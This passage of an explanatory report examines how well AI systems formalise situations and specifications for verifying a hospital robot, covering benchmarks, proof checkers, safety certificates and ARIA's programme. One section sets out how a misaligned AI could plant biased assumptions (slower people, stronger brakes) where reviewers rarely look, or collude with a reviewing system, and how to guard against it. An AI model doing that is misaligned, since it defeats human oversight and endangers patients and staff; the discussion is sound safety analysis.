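The same request could also produce different models. Each language model received each game three times, with the same prompt at temperature 0, which is meant to remove most randomness. Of the 45 combinations of language model and game, only 15 produced three equivalent models, and only four matched the reference all three times.

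Naming a country also seemed to change the models. Each cultural scenario was written with and without the country's name. Naming it lowered the average F1 by 0.02 to 0.14 for three language models and raised it by 0.01 for a fourth. The fifth has no measured figure for the version without a country. Semantic scores changed by at most 0.02. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint without evidence about a manager. With the label "Crowded India", Llama 3.3 wrote a model with eight states in which two steps led from analysing the evidence to taking action. With the label "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states.

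But each language model answered each version only once, at a temperature of 0.7, which allows more randomness than the setting used for the games. Identical requests gave different models even at temperature 0, so these results can't reliably separate the effect of the country from ordinary variation.

### What a low score shows

A low F1 score shows that an AI-written model differs from a human-written one, but doesn't show which is better. All five language models scored poorly on the same two games, averaging 0.10 and 0.13, while two other games averaged above 0.6. Djaffal and colleagues think the most likely reason is that some descriptions can reasonably be formalised in several ways.

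The score also penalises differences in the level of detail. If the reference model only has open and shut doors, a model that adds an "opening" state loses precision, although it may describe the corridor better. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored 0.68 to 0.78 for such reasons, even though their rules were not in doubt. With the looser comparison, the game models score between 0.52 and 0.82 on average, depending on the language model. An average F1 of 0.366 therefore doesn't mean that the models were 37 per cent correct.

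In other ways the score is too lenient. If a robot and a person 10 metres apart approach each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second, they meet after four seconds. With one-second steps, a comparison that stops after three steps would miss the collision. The score for games also ignores what each player can observe, so a model in which the robot sees through the linen trolley could count as an exact match.

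The language models worked on the games with their reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use. Human reviewers have not yet judged whether the resulting models capture the situations, and no one ran a planner on them to find out whether the differences would change a decision.

F1 also penalizes missing and added structure equally, which is wrong for a safety argument. A model with a coverage of 0.5 and a precision of 0.8 has the same F1 as the corridor example above, but it leaves out half of what can happen. Missing movements by people can invalidate a proof, whereas extra ones only make the robot more cautious. Extra abilities for the robot are dangerous because a proof might rely on braking power that the robot doesn't have. The invented bids are a similar fault, since they give a planner strategies that the real game lacks. An engineer would learn more from a list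 of the differences than from the score.

### Planning problems

Researchers in automated planning have made similar measurements, mostly with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions, with their conditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating text into problem files. More than 96 per cent of the AI-written files had correct syntax, but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning.

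Newer language models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sets of about 60 problems from Planetarium and a second benchmark. After up to two rounds of repair, 93 to 100 per cent of the files in each set were equivalent in meaning to the reference. But both models received a correct domain file with each problem, so somebody had already chosen the vocabulary and the rules of the world.

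Rosa and colleagues also tried problems that involve durations or numerical quantities. Here, 93 to 100 per cent of the files passed every automatic check, including whether a planner could find a valid plan, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference exactly. Some of the others may still have the right meaning, but no test of equivalence was available for these problems, so the share of files with the right meaning is unknown.

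Writing the domain file as well is closer to writing a world model. *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark of 103 domains, separately scores whether a file is executable and how well the conditions and effects of its actions match a reference. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that giving the language model a validator's error messages can greatly improve the syntax, but that the resulting world models are still of limited use unless the system also gathers the missing knowledge about the domain.

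*PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether the resulting plans work when a simulator carries them out. It doesn't compare the model with a reference, since several encodings of the same domain can be right. Simulating the plans is a fair test of whether the model is useful for planning, but a delivery plan can succeed many times even if the model leaves out running nurses.

### From requirements to specifications

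A safety argument also needs a formal specification, and AI systems make similar errors when they write one. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents. Six language models translated each one five times into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The researchers checked all 450 formulas by hand. Depending on the language model, 63 to 83 per cent were correct. The most common fault was leaving out part of the requirement.

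One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17 per cent of its translations were right. Many of the wrong ones allowed the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when either did. The same mistake in the hospital would turn "the robot may move except when a door is open" into "if no door is open, the robot may move", which a robot could satisfy while driving past an open door.

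Repeated attempts at the same requirement varied here too, with two attempts having the same form only 37 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Disagreement between attempts is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

If the AI system is also given the software, it may describe what the software does instead of what the software should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them faulty. The language models received each program with its requirement but no indication of whether the program was correct. The verifier should report a failure when it checks a faulty program against a faithful specification.

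With its thinking mode off, GPT-5.5 wrote syntactically valid specifications for 80.5 per cent of the faulty programs, but Wang and colleagues classed the specification as faithful for only 26.0 per cent. For another third of the programs, the specification was too complex for their method to classify, so the true share of faithful specifications could be as high as 60 per cent. The verifier accepted the faulty program in 33 cases. In six of them, the specification was too weak to expose the fault, and in the other 27, GPT-5.5 had copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification.

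Specifications that are easier to prove can also be less faithful to the request. For correct programs, 36.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's specifications passed the verifier when the model was given only the code, compared with 25.2 per cent when it was also given the requirement. In one example, the task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows ring by ring. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it also had the requirement, it defined the shape ring by ring, which was closer to the request. The verifier couldn't complete that proof, so a team that keeps whichever specification passes would choose the copied formula.

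A successful proof is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes 182 pairs of program descriptions and deliberately mismatched contracts, and the verifier accepts the program in every case. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between what people mean and what their specifications require the "intent gap", and describes it as the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software.

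### When the text is precise

The best results come from mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted translations of only 57.7 per cent of the 227 as faithful to the original meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 valid translations that the judges rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Lean's error messages were the main reason the agent produced so much valid code, but nearly half of the valid translations they added failed the faithfulness check.

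Two newer language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made far fewer errors. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83 per cent of each model's translations after a single attempt, compared with 21 per cent of its own. A further review classed only four of the two models' 54 rejected translations as wrong and attributed most of the other rejections to errors by the judge. The reviewers were AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed some of its own translations. But on earlier translations, the same procedure had agreed with human reviewers about as well as the human reviewers agreed with one another. For precise text, the newest language models seem to have closed most of the gap between valid and faithful translations.

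However, a textbook statement is unusually complete, because its author has already decided which objects it is about, what to assume and what follows. A ward manager describing a corridor has made few of these decisions.

### Choosing what to model

Existing software is an intermediate case, because the code determines what the software does but not which parts of it belong in a model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could model real systems in TLA+, a language for describing software in which many things happen at once. It compared the results with logs of the running software, so it needed no reference model. For a spinlock, a small mechanism that lets one task at a time use a shared resource, the best of five attempts reproduced 80 to 100 per cent of the kinds of action in the logs. For Etcd Raft, which keeps several computers in agreement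 about shared data, the best result was 15 per cent, and three of the four language models produced nothing that could be scored.

Those language models date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better. The method is useful for safety work because it compares a model with logs of what the system actually did. A model that allows any behavior would also match the logs, so Cheng and colleagues separately check that each model has the properties the real system should have.

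With a less careful test, researchers can mistake validity for fidelity. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that at most 8.6 per cent of attempts by 25 open-weight language models were semantically correct. But an attempt counted as correct if it passed a model checker, and a model of the wrong system can also pass. Many of the language models were small or old, and technical faults in the test caused some of the failures.

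*Specula* (2026), which describes a system that writes TLA+ models from code, finds that AI-written models often omit important behaviour and allow states that the real system never reaches. It also finds that AI agents cannot reliably choose the level of detail without an expert's guidance.

Across these tests, the language models wrote valid code far more reliably than they chose a suitable formalisation. Their translations were most faithful where someone had already made the main choices, as in the textbook statements and the planning problems with a ready-made domain file. The comparison is imperfect because the tests used different models and scored them differently. The newest models in the Lean experiment came out after those that Djaffal and colleagues tested on open-ended situations, and newer models may also be better at choosing what to model.

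Better language models won't remove all of the difficulty, because a description can leave out facts that the model needs. If a description of the corridor doesn't mention how fast nurses run, a language model can't find the speed in the text. It can ask, or assume a cautious speed and point out the assumption. Engineers could avoid some errors by listing the players, their possible actions and the level of detail before the AI system starts writing, but they would then be doing by hand the part of the work that these tests suggest is hardest to automate.

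## Can AI systems check a model, and who checks them?

An AI system that has written a model of the hospital corridor can also help check it. Checking the model means showing both that a conclusion, such as "the robot never hits anyone", follows from the model and that the model fits the corridor. A computer can determine whether a proof of the conclusion is valid from the model and the proof alone, but somebody has to compare the model with the real corridor to see whether it fits.

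### Untrusted search and trusted checking

People who receive a proof from an AI system don't have to trust the system, because a separate program can check the proof. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Factorising numbers is similar. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the answer, whoever suggested it.

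In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so it should reject an invalid proof written by an AI system. This safeguard can still fail if the kernel has a bug, or if the AI system proves an easier statement than the one people asked for. To prevent this substitution, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets its AI agent write only the body of a proof. The agent cannot change the definitions, the hypotheses or the theorem, and software rejects any proof that leaves out a step or adds assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms.

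Even a weak searcher can be useful if its suggestions go through a reliable checker. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to help simplify processor designs, and a solver tested each of its suggestions. They chose the model as a balance between cost and quality.

### A certificate for braking

Some proofs rest on a certificate, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but is easier to check, and whose validity implies the property wanted. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives each state of the model a number. For a system that changes in steps, it proves safety if it meets three conditions:

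1. $B \ge 0$ in every state where the system can start.
2. $B < 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. No step leads from a state with $B \ge 0$ to a state with $B < 0$.

The system then starts on the non-negative side and can never cross to the side that contains the unsafe states. (Some researchers reverse the signs.)

Suppose the robot is approaching a closed fire door $d$ metres ahead. Ten times a second, its software sets the speed to $(d-0.5)/2$ metres per second, with an upper limit of 1. In a tenth of a second, the robot covers at most a twentieth of $d-0.5$, so the next distance $d'$ satisfies

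$$d' \;\ge\; d - \frac{d-0.5}{20}$$

The robot starts at least 2 metres away, and the unsafe states are those with $d \le 0$, where it touches the door. A good candidate is $B(d) = d - 0.5$. At the start, $B$ is at least 1.5, and at contact it is at most −0.5. For the remaining condition, subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the inequality gives

$$B(d') \;\ge\; 0.95\,B(d)$$

so $B$ cannot become negative if it was not negative before. This short calculation covers every starting distance and any number of steps. If an AI system had proposed $d - 3$ instead, the check would have failed at $d = 2$, and the system could have used that counterexample to improve its guess.

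A Lyapunov function, which shrinks as a system settles down, is also a certificate. It must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. For distances of half a metre or more, $V(d) = d - 0.5$ meets these conditions. $V$ shrinks by a tenth of a metre per step while the robot is at full speed and by 5 per cent per step after that, so the robot's distance from the door gets ever closer to half a metre.

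Both proofs treat the door as fixed. If a porter pushes it open from the far side, it swings towards the robot, and the distance can shrink by most of a metre within a second. No step of the model includes this movement, so the certificate is valid but does not protect the robot or the porter.

### Certificates that AI systems find

For more complicated systems, finding the function is the hard part. Cao and colleagues have a language model propose one, and software turns each condition into a separate claim. Solvers then look for a state that violates each claim. If the solvers can't find such a state or rule one out, an AI agent tries to prove the claim in Lean.

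In one example with two variables, the language model proposed $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and a rule for steering the system. Solvers quickly confirmed three of the four claims. The last claim involved a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The agent proved that claim in Lean on its third attempt, after using error messages to fix a wrong name and a mismatched argument.

The method certified 81 of 105 systems. It certified 57 with solvers alone, 60 with Lean alone, and 63 when the language model had a single attempt without feedback. Cao and colleagues also rechecked the certificates from five older methods, which had certified 19 of the 51 systems they could handle. Of those 19 certificates, 11 met the exact conditions, four met only an approximate version that a solver could establish, and four failed. A hospital that receives a "certified" robot should therefore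 ask exactly which conditions the checker tested.

### Neural certificates

When a system has too many variables for anyone to guess a formula, a neural network can serve as the function. Developers train it on sampled steps of the system until the conditions hold for every sample. A solver then checks the conditions for all states and returns any counterexamples for further training. Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that this method does not need a finite abstraction, so it may avoid some of the state explosion that comes with one. However, the solver still has to reason about the whole state space, which can be slow for a large network.

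Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues first applied the idea to hardware model checking in *Neural Model Checking* (2024). They trained networks to prove that something eventually happens, such as a circuit answering a request. The network computes a rank that never rises and falls whenever the system passes through certain states. Since the rank cannot fall forever, the circuit must eventually answer. For a counter that must reach 60, for example, the rank could be the number of steps left. On a set of 194 tasks, with any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than one academic model checker, 34 per cent more than another and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial one.

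A year later, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, by the same team (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues), added proofs that something never happens. In its 634-task test, the new method was faster than the leading model checkers on 61 per cent of the tasks that combined "never" with "eventually", and at least 10,000 times faster on 27 per cent. On pure "never" tasks, the kind that matters most for collisions, it only matched the best existing tools. But most of those tasks were easy, since every method finished 80 per cent of them in under a second.

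*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles much larger systems by considering only monotone ones, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a suitable traffic network, for example, more cars now never means fewer cars later. If a state is unsafe when some variable is too high, a verifier can divide the state space into boxes and check only the lowest and highest corner of each. The method certified a network with 13,659 variables in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator runs. A competing method that covers the space with samples would have needed at least on the order of $2^{13{,}659}$ runs.

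This avoids exponential growth, but the guarantee holds only if the system is monotone and the simulator is right, and the method assumes both. The corridor is not obviously monotone, since more people ahead make the robot slower. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may allow behaviour that the original lacks, which would make a robot more cautious.

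### The Riemann hypothesis

Proof checkers can now handle enormous proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

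The Lean community certified the proof the next day and listed its findings in the blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof. The checkers read an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

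Checking took far less time than the months of work behind the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a 64-thread computer. On 25 November, a team that included Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same theorems and that six kernels accept it.

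The size of a proof is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was for the developers of seL4. But the Riemann proof provides no evidence about whether a model matches the real world, because its statement does not describe a place that somebody could measure. The hypothesis takes two lines in Lean's library, and the definitions behind them fully determine what it means. For the robot, the corresponding statement includes the whole model of the corridor. Any line of that model, such as one about how fast nurses run, may be wrong about the hospital, and a longer proof would not reveal the error.

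Shortening a world model is riskier than shortening a proof. An AI system can safely cut a proof to a fraction of its length because the kernel checks the result against the same theorem, but if it shortens a world model, it may delete a hazard. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a proof that the short model over-approximates the long one, though that proof will not reveal a hazard missing from the long model.

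### Comparing a model with the world

AI systems can still help people find where a model is wrong. They can search the robot's logs for observations that contradict the model. For example, a single person recorded walking at 1.9 metres per second refutes a walking-speed cap of 1.5, once somebody has ruled out a scanner fault. AI systems can also look for situations in which the proof has the least margin, so engineers know what to measure most carefully.

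Another way is to list the assumptions a proof relies on. Lean does this for mathematics, and Rubinstein's check showed that the Riemann proof depends on only three standard axioms. For the robot, the list might include the top walking speed, the braking power and how long doors take to open. Engineers can remove each assumption in turn and see whether a proof is still possible.

Such a list contains only assumptions that somebody wrote down. The proof about the fire door also needs the door to stay shut, but nobody wrote that into the model. To find hidden assumptions, an AI system can suggest events that the model lacks, add them one at a time and rerun the verifier. If the proof fails when the model allows the door to open, the proof depended on the door staying shut. Most of the suggested events will probably be harmless or absurd, and somebody who knows the ward has to judge the rest.

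AI systems can also propose rival models and design tests to distinguish between them. Suppose one model assumes the robot brakes at 1 metre per second per second whatever it carries, while a rival lowers this to 0.7 under a full load. For a fully loaded robot moving at 1 metre per second, the first model predicts a stopping distance of 50 centimetres and the second predicts 71. Both make the same prediction for an empty robot, so even 1,000 empty runs cannot distinguish between them. A few stops with a full load of saline could do so if engineers can measure the distance to within a few centimetres.

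This method works well for brakes, which engineers can test whenever they like. They can't set fire to a ward to see how visitors behave, and a drill may not show how visitors would behave in a real fire. The method also distinguishes only between models that somebody has proposed. If both models are wrong about wet floors, tests on a dry floor will still favour one of them.

### When several models agree

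A hospital might ask five AI systems to model the corridor separately and take agreement as a sign that the models are right. Agreement is stronger evidence if the systems make their mistakes for separate reasons.

Suppose the hospital initially thinks it equally likely that nurses sometimes run and that they never do. If they do run, each AI system leaves running out of its model 10 per cent of the time. If they never run, no system includes it. After one system produces a model that leaves out running, the chance that nurses run falls from 50 to 9.1 per cent. If the systems' errors are independent, all five leave it out once in 100,000 times ($0.1^5$) when nurses do run, so five models without it lower the chance to about 0.001 per cent.

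Now suppose that the systems work from the same description of the ward, and that it misleads all five in 8 per cent of cases where nurses do run. Each system still errs in 10 per cent of those cases, but most of its errors are now shared with the other four. If all five models leave out running, the chance that nurses run falls only to 7.4 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent after one such model. A hundred more models built from that description would hardly lower it further.

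Language models may make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text, and in the tests by Djaffal and colleagues, all five did badly on the same two games. New evidence should help more than additional language models. One world model could be built from the ward's description, another from the robot's logs and a third from accident reports, and a person could time nurses during a real emergency.

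Developers of proof checkers also try to avoid shared errors. Different people independently wrote several of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof. *NeuralCert* (2026), a tool for finding mathematical constructions, uses separate programs for discovery, certification and verification, with no shared code for evaluating numbers. But separate checkers cannot correct a false assumption about the corridor if they all receive it as part of the problem.

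### What people have to audit

ARIA's plan requires people to audit the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, but not to read the proofs themselves. Ammann wants tools that show these auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and that help people express knowledge that is partial, tacit or spread among several of them. For instance, a porter may know that beds drift to the left without having thought of this as relevant to safety.

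The tools should also record where each choice came from. A ward manager who sees a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second could then find out whether it came from measurements, a textbook or a guess by an AI system. Other organisations, such as a regulator, also need assurance that the proof applies to the system in use, for example that the robot in the corridor runs the software the engineers verified. If all this succeeds, Ammann expects a small team to be able to audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents.

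People may not be able to review such large models. A careful reviewer who covers 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours for a 4,000-line model, about ten weeks for 76,000 lines, and about 50 years for 17 million. A team could divide up the reading, but then nobody would see how all the parts interact. Reviewers may also find it easier to notice a wrong line than a missing one.

Explanations written by AI may help, but they can lag behind the proofs. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with three AI systems, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians can accept the theorem while they work on understanding it, because the kernels have checked the proof. The hospital has no kernel to check its assumptions, so somebody has to understand them before the robot starts work.

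A hospital could test its reviewers by planting errors in the model. If they find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones, their success rate is about 75 per cent, which suggests that there were 40 real errors and that 10 remain. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The method probably underestimates omissions that never occurred to anyone, because nobody could have planted errors like them.

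### How an AI system could bias a model

An AI system can bias a model without anyone intending it. If its developers reward it for completed proofs, training will favour models that make proofs easier by making people slower and brakes stronger. Each change may look harmless, but in the distance rule of Mitsch and colleagues, lowering people's top speed by 10 per cent and raising braking power by 10 per cent together reduce the required gap from about 2.5 to 2.1 metres.

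A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might make such changes deliberately and put them where reviewers seldom look. Spot checks would offer little protection, since reviewers who read a random 5 per cent of the lines have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single altered line. Having a copy of the same AI system review the model may not help either, since it could have the same aims and blind spots.

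One remedy is for people to approve the model and the specification before a system starts searching for a proof, and to prevent that system from editing either. Cao and colleagues enforce this separation for individual claims. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was similarly protected because it was already in Lean's library.

Engineers could also treat changes to the model differently depending on whether they add or remove possible behaviours. If a solver shows that the new version over-approximates the old one, meaning that it allows every behaviour the old one did, the change cannot hide a hazard. Any change that rules out a behaviour would need evidence from the hospital. This requirement would catch the changes that assume slower people or better brakes, but it would not help if the first version was already biased.

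Another option is to reward a different AI system for each event it finds that is missing from the model, breaks the proof, and can happen, as confirmed by staff. Its incentives would then oppose those of the system that wrote the model. The two systems might still share blind spots, or even cooperate, so people would need to take some of the important measurements themselves. Monitors could catch some of the remaining errors by comparing the model with what happens while the robot drives.

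Ammann lists the reliability of the AI systems among the programme's open questions. The plan assumes that these systems can greatly speed up the work without people trusting them blindly, but how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. If people cannot rely on an AI system to point out doubtful assumptions, they will have to find more of them by hand, which is slow and cannot be done by a proof checker.

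## What has been tried in engineering practice?

Before language models could write proofs, an American military programme tested how well formal verification protects real vehicles. ARIA has since tried to use AI to make such work much cheaper. Safety engineers at the University of York and elsewhere have worked on the steps that come before any proof, such as recording what causes what and listing what could go wrong. So far, engineers have made the most progress when modelling software.

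### Verified drones and helicopters

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the programme began by giving a "Red Team" of professional hackers six weeks and full access to the vehicles' source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one test, it made a quadcopter in flight ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

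Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it is free of memory errors, which many attacks exploit, and that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved that every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually affects the motors. The Red Team spent another six weeks on this version and failed to break in.

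In the second phase, the researchers added a camera application running on ordinary, unverified Linux. It shared a computer with the code that communicates with the ground station, and the verified seL4 kernel kept the two apart. This time, the Red Team started with full control of the Linux side. It destroyed the camera application during a flight but could not disturb anything the quadcopter needed to fly. Boeing configured an optionally piloted helicopter similarly, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

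HACMS used nondeterminism to model attackers who could know the whole design and send any message at any time, so nobody had to study how hackers behave. But the programme assumed that attackers had no physical access and that the hardware worked correctly. The proof about valid messages covers only messages that arrive, so an attacker could still jam the radio.

Fisher and colleagues stress that such results apply only if the assumptions hold. They give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs found bugs even in CompCert. Some were in a part the proof did not cover, and others were in its model of the hardware. In the verified part, after six years of computer time, the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

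If engineers built the hospital robot this way, they could prove that nobody on the hospital's wireless network can take it over, but that proof would not show that the robot will avoid hitting a nurse who runs into its path.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Its original aim, described in its first thesis in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's work before anyone relied on it. The plan had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and applications.

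Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its second phase closed. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple thought general models would probably soon acquire many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, and that it was therefore more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30 per cent of the whole budget, to the mathematical tools.

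Later events mostly support that decision. General-purpose AI agents wrote most of the proof about the xv6 kernel, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But these successes were in writing code and proofs. Language models did much worse when Djaffal and colleagues asked them to formalise open-ended situations, and it is less clear that they will learn to do this without special effort.

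The programme has also changed its political aim. Ammann, who wrote the new thesis of May 2026 as programme director, considers an early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software and infrastructure.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these connections, and moving to the internet has exposed them to attack. Dalrymple cited HACMS, which Kathleen Fisher had led before she was chosen as ARIA's next chief executive, as evidence that verified software can be made meaningfully secure. AI might now make building such software faster and cheaper.

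In May 2026, Ammann reported that the tooling strand was fully funded but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. ARIA's *Funded projects* advertises a rolling call for cybersecurity proposals. The theory teams include one at Oxford working on formally certifying AI agents and one at York developing ULTIMATE, a framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

Capucci and Myers, whose rule for combining components appeared in April 2026, both lead projects in this group. Their result is a theorem, and no one has yet shown that it is useful on a deployed system. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people using the programme's tools after it ends.

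### Why software came first

A firewall is much easier to specify than a safe corridor. Let $F(x)$ be the set of packets that the firewall lets through when it receives the input $x$, and let $k$ be a secret key. The central requirement might be

$$p \in F(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{valid}_k(p) \qquad \text{for every input } x$$

In words, every packet $p$ that gets through carries a code that is valid for the key. The input can be any sequence of bits. This covers every possible attacker on the network, including ones nobody has thought of, because a network connection delivers only bits. Engineers therefore know that their list of inputs is complete without having to measure anything.

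The remaining doubt is whether an attacker could guess or steal a valid code. If codes are 128 bits long and an attacker tries a billion a second for a century, the chance of success is about 1 in $10^{20}$, assuming no attack works better than guessing. The formula doesn't cover the much greater danger that an employee sells the key.

This requirement, like the cap on the robot's speed commands, concerns inputs and outputs, so it needs hardly any world model. But to prove that nobody gets hurt, the robot's engineers have to describe how scanner readings relate to people, and no interface specification lists everything people can do.

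Even in software, the effort depends on how easily people can say what "correct" means. Fisher and colleagues compare the seL4 kernel, whose proof took 11 person-years, with the CompCert compiler, which took three person-years in total. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the original program prescribes, but no comparably short description exists for a correct kernel. Saying what "correct" means for the hospital corridor is probably harder still.

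ARIA had other reasons for changing the plan, so the change is not evidence that physical models are infeasible. Dalrymple expected AI to change society sooner than the original plan had assumed, and work on information technology gives faster feedback than work on physical systems. Ammann still lists medical devices, energy grids and robots among people as possible later applications. One proposed design has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about their combined behavior. But if the early demonstrations are firewalls and cryptographic software, their success will be weak evidence of whether AI can write a faithful model of a hospital.

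Ammann also wants to formalise scientific models, for example in epidemiology and climate science. Because the causes in these fields are often uncertain, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic would be useful but could still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

### Structural causal world models

At York, Zou and colleagues work on this harder part of the problem. Their structural causal world models build on structural causal models, which *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) defines as having four parts:

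$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{F}, P(\mathcal{U}))$$

The exogenous variables $\mathcal{U}$ are outside influences that the model does not explain, and $P(\mathcal{U})$ gives their probabilities. The model explains the endogenous variables $\mathcal{V}$ through the structural equations $\mathcal{F}$, which calculate each one from its direct causes.

Suppose the only exogenous variable for the hospital robot is whether it is night. At night, cleaners mop the floor and the pharmacy sends out full loads of saline, and neither happens by day. The robot decelerates at 1 metre per second per second when it is empty on a dry floor. A full load multiplies this by 0.7 and a wet floor by 0.8. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 50 centimetres to stop by day and 89 centimetres at night, according to the braking term in the distance rule.

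In the causal model, banning full loads would cut the night-time distance from 89 centimetres to 63. The engineer calculates this by replacing the equation for the load with "never full" and leaving the other equations unchanged, so the floor is still wet. An engineer who looks only at the logs might conclude that the ban would cut the distance to 50 centimetres.

Zou and colleagues intend their models for traceable hazard analysis, for passing safety requirements down through a system, and for adjusting safety limits to the circumstances. In the corridor, the hazard might be that the robot reaches someone before it stops. If the robot must be able to brake within 75 centimetres, it can do so at full speed with a full load or on a wet floor, but not with both. The engineer can then add a limit of 0.9 metres per second for a fully loaded robot on a wet floor, and anyone can later trace that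 limit back to the hazard.

The worked examples from York concern automated driving. Zou describes a car validated for a certain range of visibility. If fog reduces visibility below that range, the car has to detect this and determine what it means for safe driving.

Zou also points out that a car's planner, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may each rest on a different model and define acceptable risk differently. A shared causal model would make such contradictions easier to find. But anything missing from that model would be missing from all four, so engineers would still want some evidence that does not depend on it.

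#### Which parts need people?

Software can estimate some of a causal model from data. The robot's logs, together with a few brake tests, would give the factors 0.7 and 0.8. But engineers cannot tell from the logs why wet floors and full loads occur together. Perhaps saline bags leak, so that full loads cause the wet floors. Such a model would fit the logs equally well, but it would predict that banning full loads dries the floor and cuts the braking distance to 50 centimetres. Engineers could settle the question by asking a cleaner or, failing that, by sending the robot out with light loads for a few nights and checking the floor.

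Structural causal models do not represent time by default, and adding it makes them larger. *Generating Causal Explanations* uses the simplest method, which is to copy the variables for each time step and let each copy depend only on the step before. A model that describes a robot and two people with 12 quantities then needs 1,200 variables to cover ten seconds at ten steps a second.

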